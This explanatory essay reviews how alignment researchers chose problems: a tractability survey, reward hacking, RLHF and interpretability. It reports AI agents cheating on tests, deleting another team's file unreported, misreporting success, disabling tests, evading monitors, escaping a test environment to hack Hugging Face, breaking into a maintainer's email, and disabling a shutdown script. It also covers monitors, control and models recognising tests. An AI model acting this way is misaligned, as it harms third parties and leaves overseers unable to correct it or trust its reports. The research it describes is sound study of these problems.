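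Finally, he answered those, especially at MIRI, who thought that nobody could align prosaic AI. Proving that a problem has no solution requires ruling out every possible solution, and he thought their arguments fell far short of this. He also thought that if these critics were right, people needed to find out early, because they could not catch up on alignment later and would have to coordinate to avoid disaster.

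Christiano correctly forecast how developers would build AI, as Ngo (2026) acknowledges in *What just happened?*, a critical history of the field by a former OpenAI researcher. But Ngo thinks Christiano was wrong to contrast prosaic alignment with understanding intelligence. The objection is a good one, because although developers can build an AI without that understanding, researchers may still need it to align the result. For this reason Ngo now favours agent foundations as a way to align neural networks.

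The tractability premise has held up less well. In 2016, nobody could observe a program lying about whether its code had passed a test, because no program could write and discuss software well enough. Christiano's argument also gives limited support to experiments, because he described the alignment proposals of the time as so undeveloped that researchers would need good ideas before they knew which experiments to run.

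### A price and a deadline

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, defined tractability by what a particular sum could achieve in a particular time. They invited 515 researchers to rate technical work on the reliability and security of AI, and 53 did so. Respondents chose the categories they knew, then rated areas within them from 1 to 5 according to how strongly they agreed with two statements:

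- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million of extra investment over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances.

An area's "promise" was the product of the two averages, with a maximum of 25. Of the 105 areas, 29 received too few ratings for a score.

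The tractability question partly includes neglectedness, which otherwise seems to be missing. In Cotton-Barratt's formula, tractability multiplied by neglectedness is the share of a problem solved per extra unit of resources. Asking what a fixed $10 million would achieve is close to asking for that quantity, since the same sum changes a field with little funding much more than a well-funded one.

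Forecasting which new abilities models will gain as they grow scored highest. Its importance averaged 5.00 and its tractability 4.25, giving it a promise score of 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25. Only three people rated its importance, and four rated its tractability. If a fourth person had given it 3 for importance, that average would have fallen to 4.50 and the promise score to 19.13, moving the area from first place to joint fourth. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as directional.

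| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 1 |
| Monitoring language-model agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 4 |
| Control of untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 15 |
| Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 32 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 | 39 |
| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 44 |
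| Decision theory | 3.70 | 3.20 | 11.84 | 53 |
| Embedded agency | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 59 |

In their summary, O'Brien and colleagues identify eight areas as highly important but not tractable on this scale, although their full results list nine. Most concern security, such as controlling who can access a model or protecting the hardware and software it depends on. Ranked by importance alone, access control would have come joint third. Another is eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model's answers to match the information it has learned, even when people cannot check them. It came 39th, but would have come joint ninth with the top area's tractability score.

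Slow research rates poorly under this definition even if everyone expects it to succeed. Suppose a problem needs $100 million and ten years, and researchers would spend the first two years building tools and finding out which ideas fail. A respondent could be sure that the programme would work and still deny that $10 million would bring measurable advances in two years. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest larger programmes lasting several years for the eight areas. Their definition suits a funder who has $10 million and wants results soon, but if every funder ranked problems this way, nobody would start the ten-year programme.

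The definition explains only part of the low ranking of theory. Embedded agency, which studies agents that are part of the world they reason about, is close to MIRI's original agenda. It would have ranked only 28th even with the top-ranked area's tractability score, because respondents also rated its importance as modest. The 11 people who rated it had chosen theoretical foundations as a category they knew, though some may have been experts in formal verification or control theory.

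Being ready for experiments in 2016 also did not guarantee a problem lasting interest. Safe reinforcement learning for robots and other systems that are not language models is one of the nearest descendants of safe exploration, and it was among the areas with too few ratings to score.

### Searching under the streetlight

Wentworth (2024) argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most alignment researchers worked where progress was easy rather than on the problems that stood in the way of a solution. He compared them to the drunk in an old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He had hoped that the field would settle on a shared approach and then progress much faster, but he considered that hope "basically dead" by December 2024.

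A field can drift this way without anyone intending it. People who choose easier problems publish sooner, find jobs and train the next newcomers. One reader of the essay suspected that AI companies add to the effect by hiring excellent engineers, who can make immediate progress on a well-defined task without thinking long about which direction is worth taking.

Searching where the light is good can be sensible even when the keys are probably elsewhere. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the keys are under the streetlight and a 95% chance that they are in the dark park. An hour's search would find keys that are under the light 90% of the time, but keys that are in the park only 2% of the time. The first hour under the light therefore has a 4.5% chance of success, compared with 1.9% in the park. If that hour fails, a second one there has only about a 0.5% chance, so the searcher should move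 to the park. The drunk is wrong to search under the light because he knows he dropped the keys in the park. Wentworth is similarly confident that the easy problems are not the ones that matter, but someone less sure could reasonably spend some time on them first.

The survey gives the charge some support. O'Brien and colleagues noted that nine of the 15 highest-ranked areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm, rather than removing its causes. Respondents rated these areas as important, so they did not think they were giving up importance for ease. But they were judging the risk of harm above 100 deaths or $10 billion. Someone who cares mainly about human survival might rank the areas very differently. The survey cannot show how, because preventing extinction and preventing a much smaller disaster can both score 5.

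Defenders of present-day research reply that experiments reveal mistakes. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues suggested using a second AI to look for cases where an agent had earned its reward dishonestly, and warned that this checker would have to be more powerful than the agent. OpenAI later rewarded models partly on a monitor's assessment of their reasoning. Under strong optimisation, the models kept cheating and concealed their intent. Researchers could have suspected this in advance, but the experiment showed that it happened in real models. An organiser of ILIAD, a conference that Wentworth had praised, also thought blanket dismissals of mainstream work were silly. The organiser considered research on debate vitally important, and thought alarming demonstrations probably had a large influence on policy even if they were less exciting as science.

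Another reply is that people have to solve easier problems before harder ones. Amodei and colleagues hoped, for example, that agents that learn from occasional rewards would be a strong first step towards supervising work that people can seldom check. This reply is persuasive only if solving the easier problem helps with the harder one. Taylor and colleagues' condition is a useful test here, because a method that works only while a system is less clever than its supervisors does not help them supervise a cleverer one.

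Others point to the poor record of problems chosen in the abstract. Aschenbrenner (2023), in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, argued that basically all progress in deep learning had been empirical, often through crude tricks and intuition, and expected the same of alignment. He was criticising Christiano, whose research had by then become highly mathematical. But researchers can usually measure whether a change made AI more capable, while they cannot always tell whether it made AI more honest, since a dishonest system may pass the same tests as an honest one. MIRI's disappointing results are more direct evidence against choosing problems in the abstract, though they come from a small group working on a few approaches.

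### Reward hacking after ten years

Reward hacking is a good test of the case for studying present-day systems. In 2016, most research on it was theoretical, and Amodei and colleagues wanted experiments that would induce the problem and test solutions. Some striking examples already existed, such as an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to produce a timekeeping circuit but instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Amodei and colleagues traced reward hacking to six general causes, including imperfect perception, bugs that multiply as systems become more complicated, and measures that stop tracking the goal once an agent optimizes them heavily. They expected the problem to become more common as agents and their surroundings grew more complex.

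By 2026, cheating by AI agents was a practical problem for the companies that sell them. The security firm Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method. Each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect.

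OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest average cheating rate, at 0.8%. According to InternetUA's report on the results (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, so rates can differ almost eightfold between one developer's models.

The test covers more than reward hacking as Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished the task without reporting the deletion. Amodei and colleagues would probably have called this a negative side effect, like the broken vase in their paper.

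Other evidence suggests that low scores on one test do not mean the problem has gone away. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. Rates depend heavily on the kinds of cheating a test makes attractive and on how well the testers can spot cheating. When the US standards agency NIST searched records of past evaluations for agents that had obtained answers they were not supposed to see, it warned that its tool might have missed some cases.

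*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) covers 8,600 real coding sessions. In about 2% of them, an agent seriously misrepresented its success, and agents evaded monitoring about as often. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work, and some reasoned that they should not disable a test, then disabled it anyway.

Researchers in 2016 were right to expect reward hacking in complex agents, and the problem turned out to be important. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. A month later, Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. This is evidence against a broad version of Wentworth's charge, since a problem that people could study early was also connected to more serious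 ones. It is less clear that cheating simply increases with capability, because some of the most capable models have the lowest rates of cheating.

It is harder to say whether the early research helped lower those rates. The research gave researchers a shared description of the problem, a list of causes and ten kinds of possible remedy. One remedy was the "trip wire", a weakness that researchers plant to see whether an agent exploits it. Vaid's faulty programming test worked similarly, though that does not prove he took the idea from the 2016 list. The companies with the lowest rates have also employed several of the list's co-authors. This is only weak evidence that the research helped, because three of the six co-authors worked at Google when they wrote the list, and a Google model has the highest rate.

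Companies also had commercial reasons to act, so OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have worked on reducing cheating even if nobody had written about it in 2016. The early work may have saved them time, but the published rates do not show which training changes made the difference or where the ideas came from.

The rates also do not show how much the models' honesty depends on the test. Amodei and colleagues warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize a trip wire and avoid it while cheating in less obvious ways. Such a model would score well on the kind of experiment they had proposed.

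## The bet on learning from human feedback

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed five problems, including how to train an agent when people can check only a small part of what it does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) described a practical method in which people compare examples of a system's behaviour instead of writing down a goal, and the system learns from their choices. Researchers now call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is the clearest case of alignment researchers choosing a problem because they could make progress on it.

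In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) later explained the choice. He had expected simple versions of the method to run into trouble, because people often cannot judge the consequences of an action and a system might behave well only until it could get away with behaving badly. He was more interested in techniques that might overcome these difficulties. But they too relied on expensive human judgements, and before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to, along with many alignment researchers, thought training AI this way was impractical. Nobody could yet build anything more elaborate than RLHF, so he began with that.

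### How the method works

Training has three steps:

1. The system tries something, and a person looks at two samples of its behaviour and picks the better one. The person can also call a tie or decline to compare them.
2. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to score samples so that the scores predict people's choices.
3. The system practises by trial and error to earn higher scores from the reward model. Researchers call the rule by which it chooses actions its policy.

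In the 2017 version, all three steps ran at the same time, so people kept judging the system's latest behaviour. The samples were video clips one or two seconds long. For a chatbot, they are usually two answers to the same question.

The reward model treats a person's choice as a matter of probability. If it gives clip A a total score of R(A) and clip B a total of R(B), then:

probability that a person prefers A = e^R(A) ÷ (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

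Equal scores imply a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of two points implies about 88%. Chess ratings turn a gap between two players into a chance of winning in much the same way. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability could never exceed 95%.

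The reward model makes the method feasible. An agent may need thousands of hours of practice, and no one can watch it all, so a person judges a small sample and the reward model scores the rest.

### The 2017 experiment

Christiano and colleagues presented their work as a response to concerns that AI systems might pursue objectives that differ from people's values. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) described it as a step towards safe AI, because dangerous behaviour can result when programmers get a goal slightly wrong. DeepMind's co-authors also introduced it as safety research.

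The researchers hid the real score from their agents and hired contractors to compare what the agents did, giving them a one- or two-sentence description of each task. Each comparison typically took three to five seconds. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched agents that could see the real score. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert. In the driving game Enduro it did better than an agent trained on the real score, because the contractors rewarded any progress towards passing another car.

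The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task that had no existing score. This took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot practiced for about 70 simulated hours. Members of the team also spent two hours writing a formula for the same trick, which produced a less elegant flip.

Sceptics had seen cost as the main obstacle, and the experiment largely removed it. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment. For an Atari game, 5,000 comparisons took about five hours. That time would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. There was less evidence that the method was reliable. Each result with real human feedback came from a single run, and the researchers themselves gave the feedback for the backflip and for two of the eight robotics tasks.

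Two failures resembled problems that came up later. When an agent playing Pong received feedback only on its early attempts, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Human error didn't cause this, because the feedback came from a program that used the game's real score. In another test, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, which made it look as if it was holding the object. Once the researchers noticed this, they fixed it by adding lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

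### How the problem became crowded

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues cited ten earlier papers on learning from human ratings or rankings, but their closest predecessors had worked on much simpler tasks. Few people had tried to make the method work with modern neural networks.

By the middle of 2018, Christiano wanted to apply learning from human feedback to language models. An early prototype did not look promising enough to scale up, and a larger team under Geoffrey Irving finished OpenAI's first such project in 2019. The next year, OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) reported that its models wrote better summaries than models ten times larger that had learned only from examples. Some of the team then began adapting the method for products. Christiano left the company at the start of 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that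 it had 100 million monthly users by January.

Academics had also taken up learning from preferences, and *B-Pref* (2021) provided a benchmark for it. Critch had rated preference learning the least neglected of his ten areas in 2020. By 2025, AI companies had hundreds of people working on iterative alignment, which includes RLHF.

### What would have happened without the early work

Christiano defends work on learning from human feedback on the grounds that researchers make progress by solving real problems one at a time. He argues that it is hard to interest people in the failures of a method nobody has built. He also argues that proposals such as debate use much of the same machinery, and that a field that avoids engineering will be bad at it when it matters.

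He also supplied the best argument against this. Most of the follow-up work did not do well even with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. Debate and methods that split a task into parts needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected before they became interesting. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied methods that work on small models. His argument for RLHF shows that somebody had to develop it before taking the harder steps, but not that it had to happen in 2017.

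The sharpest dispute was about RLHF's effect on products. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in the discussion of Christiano's essay that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano thought ChatGPT became popular because it was a conversational assistant, was easy to use, and showed the public several years of progress at once. He believed training on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect.

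Two comparisons offer imperfect evidence of how much RLHF improves a model. OpenAI trained one version of its model on answers that reviewers rated highly, and the next with RLHF. Christiano saw real but modest differences between them, though OpenAI may have changed other things as well. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot of February 2023, which behaved so badly that he considered it commercially unviable. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, but others replied that poor training data might explain its behavior instead. One participant suggested that RLHF mainly prevents bad answers and does little to improve good ones. That would reconcile the two comparisons and make RLHF commercially important, since a company has to consider a chatbot's worst answers before releasing it.

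Christiano and Habryka were closer on the size of the effect than they first appeared. Habryka put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka said 8 to 16 weeks.

These estimates are for ChatGPT, and the early research was responsible for only part of its effect. Suppose that ChatGPT saved 12 weeks, that RLHF accounted for half of its effect, and that there was an 80% chance that someone else would have developed RLHF in time. The early research then saved 12 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.2 weeks. If nobody else would have developed it, the figure is six weeks. Christiano's own "wild" guess was that all his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 saved a few days.

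Whether others would have developed RLHF anyway therefore matters a great deal. Christiano thought that John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would obviously have tried RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman was himself motivated by safety, and that the only other company with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. His objection to the example is fair, but someone would probably have tried the method once language models were good enough to sell, because it was cheap and academics had published on the idea for years.

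Another commenter argued that if RLHF was inevitable, the early work achieved nothing, and if it was not, the work did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replied that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner or differently, and that harms have to be weighed against benefits. He was right that the dilemma is too simple, but his reply makes it difficult to claim that developing RLHF early did a lot of good and only a tiny amount of harm, because both depend on how much time the work saved. The harm could still be much smaller if the years saved came before anyone could sell the results, which was mostly true from 2017 to 2020. But during those years, models were also too weak for the follow-up research.

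Critics also worried that RLHF would hide a model's deeper faults by training away the visible ones. Christiano accepted that some behaviour looks fine but is bad, but he answered that researchers can still study models without RLHF, and that companies would otherwise cover up the same faults with cruder methods. Some of the evidence in the discussion supports him. Critics had blamed RLHF for making a model's answers oddly uniform, but OpenAI had trained that model on highly rated examples instead. Anthropic had found that models trained with RLHF expressed a desire to avoid being shut down, but large models without RLHF expressed much the same desire. Avoiding RLHF would not have prevented these faults or kept them visible. A pleasant chatbot can still make its developers and users too confident, and none of this evidence measures that effect.

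### Feedback-based training in 2026

RLHF helped turn programs that continue a text into assistants that follow instructions. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but expresses great concern about future ones.

The first weakness is that human raters often disagree. In OpenAI's 2022 study of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, two hired raters picked the same answer only about 73% of the time, according to Naru News' *What is a reward model in AI?*. The reward model predicted people's choices about 70% of the time. It can also learn their biases, such as a preference for long answers and for answers that agree with them. Even a slight preference for flattery among raters can become a strong habit in the assistant, known as sycophancy, because flattery earns the assistant a little more reward each time over many rounds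 of training.

Developers have changed the method in several ways. They use AI systems to judge answers against written principles, and some train directly on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. For programming and mathematics, they often reward answers that pass an automatic check. Flattery doesn't affect the result of such a check, but a model can learn to exploit the check's flaws, as it can exploit a person's.

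In November 2026, shortly after joining the board of OpenAI's foundation, Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series on AI safety in Toronto. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he began with "the most important sentence", that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He thought the odds were "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and Geoffrey Hinton regarded RLHF as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", because it rewards a system for getting a high score and does not teach it to want to help.

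Christiano's example was a Claude agent that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested earlier in the year. To complete its task, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub. When the project's maintainer stood in the way, it hid what it had done, invented a user to argue for the change, and broke into the maintainer's email. The agent was pursuing an assigned challenge, so the case does not show that human ratings caused the behaviour. It is better evidence about the wider danger of training systems to get results by any means their graders fail to notice.

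RLHF also assumes that people can tell better behaviour from worse. Christiano expects this to become much harder in AI development. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his prediction that people will soon struggle to follow large parts of that work and will need AI systems to review other AI systems. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview from the same month, Patel (2026) summarises his view that better graders and fixes for reward hacking should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

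Christiano had expected RLHF to run into these difficulties from the start, so he was not disowning his earlier work. But he had justified that work largely as preparation for better methods, and nine years later he did not think any of those methods was likely to be enough by itself.

### Judging the bet

The researchers were right that RLHF was tractable. Within a year they showed that a few hours of cheap labour could replace a hand-written goal, and within about three years the method was ready for products. But they were too optimistic about what came next. Christiano's schedule for language models was too short by a factor of about two and a half, and debate needed far larger models than he had expected. Someone who scores a problem highly because it leads to a more important one should therefore estimate the tractability of both.

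The early researchers were right that learning from human feedback was neglected in 2017, when many people who knew of the idea thought it would not work at scale. But that neglect was a poor guide to the following years, because a method that makes AI do what customers want was always likely to attract companies. As with any problem that companies later take up, the small number of people working on it in 2017 overstated how much one more researcher would add to the final result. The early researchers' contribution was to make the work happen sooner, and its value depends on what others did with the extra time.

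It is less certain whether the effect was good. The research gave developers a workable way to correct everyday misbehaviour and gave safety researchers realistic failures to study. It probably also sped up AI progress by days or a few weeks, or by more if ChatGPT did more to start a race between companies than either side estimated. On balance, the early research was probably somewhat beneficial, but less than its original purpose suggested. The case against releasing ChatGPT is stronger than the case against the 2017 experiment. Christiano thought it reasonable to call the release "a really destructive decision", and thought it made more sense to criticise safety-minded people for helping to train language models than for their work on RLHF.

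## The bet on interpretability

RLHF trains a model on behaviour that people can see and judge, so it offers little protection against a model that behaves well only because it expects someone to check. Interpretability was a possible way round this, because researchers can record every number inside a neural network as it runs. If they knew what the numbers meant, they might find signs of deception that behavioural tests had missed. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes a further hope that people could find the parts of a network responsible for dishonesty or bias and redesign them.

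Alignment researchers mostly promoted one branch of interpretability, called mechanistic interpretability. It tries to work out the algorithms a network has learned, much as an engineer reconstructs a program without its source code. Chris Olah, its best-known advocate, led work on it at OpenAI and later at Anthropic. When Open Philanthropy invited proposals for interpretability research in 2021, Olah wrote the description of what it wanted to fund.

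Newcomers also had practical reasons to choose interpretability. Few people worked on it, and explaining even one mechanism was enough for a paper. A student could study a small network on a single graphics card, while much of the research on making models more capable needed a large company's computers. In 2020, Critch gave interpretability the joint-highest score for helpfulness among his ten areas, though he expected companies' work to make it much less neglected by 2030.

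Companies had uses for interpretability. An Anthropic information sheet lists warnings about deceptive models alongside more reliable business products and an audit trail for regulated industries such as finance. Amodei, by then the company's chief executive, argued that looking inside models might let developers systematically block "jailbreaks", the tricks that get a model to break its rules. He also thought AI was not used for many high-stakes tasks because nobody could fully set limits on its behaviour. These commercial uses gave anyone who had joined the field because it was small reason to doubt that it would stay small.

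### Features, circuits and sparse autoencoders

A language model turns each piece of text into a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which it updates at every layer of the network. Olah's programme looked for features, which are the concepts that the activations represent. It also looked for circuits, which are the connections through which some features produce others and eventually an answer.

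The obvious place to look for a feature was a single neuron, which supplies one number in the list. Some neurons responded to one concept, but others seemed to respond to several unrelated ones, such as dogs and cars. Most of the field came to explain this by superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and the patterns overlap. A commenter on *Anthropic announces interpretability advances* quoted Olah as saying that the research was meant to lay a foundation for the field, chiefly by resolving superposition.

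Sparse autoencoders were the main attempt to do so. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

- features = ReLU(E × activations + b)
- rebuilt activations = D × features + c
- penalty = squared error of the rebuilt activations + λ × sum of the features

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimize the penalty. A larger λ leaves fewer features active at once, which makes the features easier to interpret but reduces the accuracy of the rebuilt activations. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and label it, for example as "distress".

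The method found things that nobody had known to look for. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay, credits it with showing that models represent whether they know any facts about a person or thing. Researchers also used it to uncover a goal that colleagues had hidden in a model, and a closely related tool revealed a model planning ahead without writing out the plan.

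But the rebuilt activations left a lot out. Bushnaq (2024) wrote in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when researchers replace the activations at one layer with an autoencoder's version of them, the language model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit takes autoencoders at several layers, which can make the predictions even worse. He thought outsiders missed this partly because papers reported the increase in prediction error on a linear scale, although a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0.

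Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that the conversion into computing power was hard to do well, and guessed that autoencoders could still be useful. They could be for some purposes, but an explanation with gaps this large can't show that a model has no plan to deceive, because the plan could be in the part the explanation leaves out.

### The charge of over-investment

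In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, who taught AI safety in France, published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He examined the ways supporters expected the research to reduce risk and found nearly all of them weak. He thought that detecting deception with interpretability was out of reach, and that measures to prevent deception looked more workable. He also thought too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability over other technical work.

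Ségerie's doubts about detecting deception concern tractability. If he was right, they would count against interpretability research even if few people worked on it. His complaint about junior researchers concerns crowding, and it could be correct even if the research was good.

One reply is that critics were judging an unfinished programme. The commenter who quoted Olah doubted that many people saw identifying single features as a solution to alignment, and called it an important step towards a larger goal. Christiano defended early work on RLHF similarly. But Bushnaq's figures gave reason to doubt that the later steps would follow.

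Nanda defends interpretability on more modest grounds. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he said he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models fully, but thought that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be a real help if other methods filled the gaps. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes Nanda's view that interpretability adds value as one layer of defence if its mistakes differ from those of the other layers. Suppose that behavioural tests miss 20% of dishonest models and a tool for reading activations misses 50%. If the misses are independent, only 10% of dishonest models get past both, but if the tool catches only models that the tests would have caught, 20% still get through.

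The early hope was that interpretability could show that a model was safe. According to Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, Nanda thinks that it can demonstrate misalignment but that failing to find any "tells us little". This is a good case for having the tool, but in making it Nanda concedes much of what Ségerie said.

### What Google DeepMind learned from sparse autoencoders

Nanda's team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In the first half of the year, it improved the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and few active features. But nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be for the tool to be useful, so the team learned little from the better scores.

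The team learned more when it tested the autoencoders on specific tasks. It had predicted that a detector built from a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar data better than a probe, a simple classifier trained directly on activations. This was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget selected knowledge. The team published negative results in March 2025 and made the research a lower priority. It still considered the technique useful, but not useful enough "to justify the field's levels of investment".

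According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations when researchers don't know what is going on inside a model, but simpler methods beat them when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

One of Nanda's main examples comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Henry, the model never misbehaved across 100 scenarios designed to lead it astray, but in more than 80% of them it said it suspected a test. Researchers recorded its activations on a prompt that described a scenario as fictional and on one that described it as real. The difference between the two gave them a direction that roughly represented "this is a test". When they steered the model away from such directions as it ran, it mentioned tests less often, and for some directions it misbehaved in up to 8% or 9% of cases.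 Steering with random directions had neither effect.

This is close to what supporters had wanted from the beginning, because looking inside the model revealed behaviour that testing had missed. The method didn't need a list of features or circuits, and autoencoders did no better than the difference between a single pair of prompts. The size of the effect is less certain. A direction for "this is a test" might also represent ideas about misbehaviour, so steering could cause some of the misconduct it seems to uncover. Anthropic thought that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and even at its worst the steered model misbehaved no more often than its predecessor, which did so in about 11% of cases.

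By December 2025 the Google DeepMind team had dropped its goal of explaining networks almost completely. It now advised researchers to choose a goal that matters for safety, find a task on present models that measures progress towards it, and try the simplest methods first. The team investigated, for example, why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it could not both finish its mathematics problems and allow the shutdown. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so the team did not need to examine its activations.

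In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Ngo argued that asking in advance how research will be useful steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have said how their work would be used. Others replied that most progress comes from modest steps. The team accepted that undirected research might bring larger breakthroughs and wanted part of the field to continue it, but thought too many researchers already chose it because it suited their tastes. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) objects that internal methods need more resources than external ones, so choosing between them by direct comparison discards work that would have led to understanding.

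The ambitious programme may also have failed for a reason that can be fixed. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who worked on the early circuits research, argued in 2026 that superposition is much rarer than the field assumed. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) reports that in Cammarata's audit of one open model, about 90% of neurons seemed to have one main job and only 2% to 4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. Sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons. Goodfire calls its audits preliminary, but if they hold up, researchers spent years on a tool for separating concepts that were mostly separate already, and a full explanation could be more tractable than it looked in 2025.

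### Anthropic turns to translation

Anthropic's team held to the original aim for longer. In June 2026, *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called sparse autoencoders a valuable but unwieldy tool for studying safety-relevant behaviour. Even a short conversation can produce thousands of feature activations to interpret, and many concern grammar or other matters irrelevant to safety. One proposed remedy was to average the activations over a whole turn. A model acting as judge chose the resulting features as the better full description of the turn 77% of the time, but they were worse for telling turns apart, with 74% accuracy compared with 95%.

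In May 2026 the company had also introduced a tool that works without a list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy receives an activation and describes it in words. The other reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for getting close to the original activation, so a description that leaves out something important gets a lower reward.

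This training doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, but they became more informative as it went on. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and other methods supported the finding. AI agents using the tool also beat the alternatives at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* points out that the describing model can invent thoughts, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which words. Anyone relying on a description therefore has to check it by another method.

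In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's team was now concentrating on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

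Lindsey's reasons have more to do with how important interpretability is than with how many people work on it. Companies have relied on reading what models write as they reason, and this may stop working. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's researchers also need to explain why the company's models have attacked real systems or covered up what they had done, and the explanation often depends on what a model was representing when it acted.

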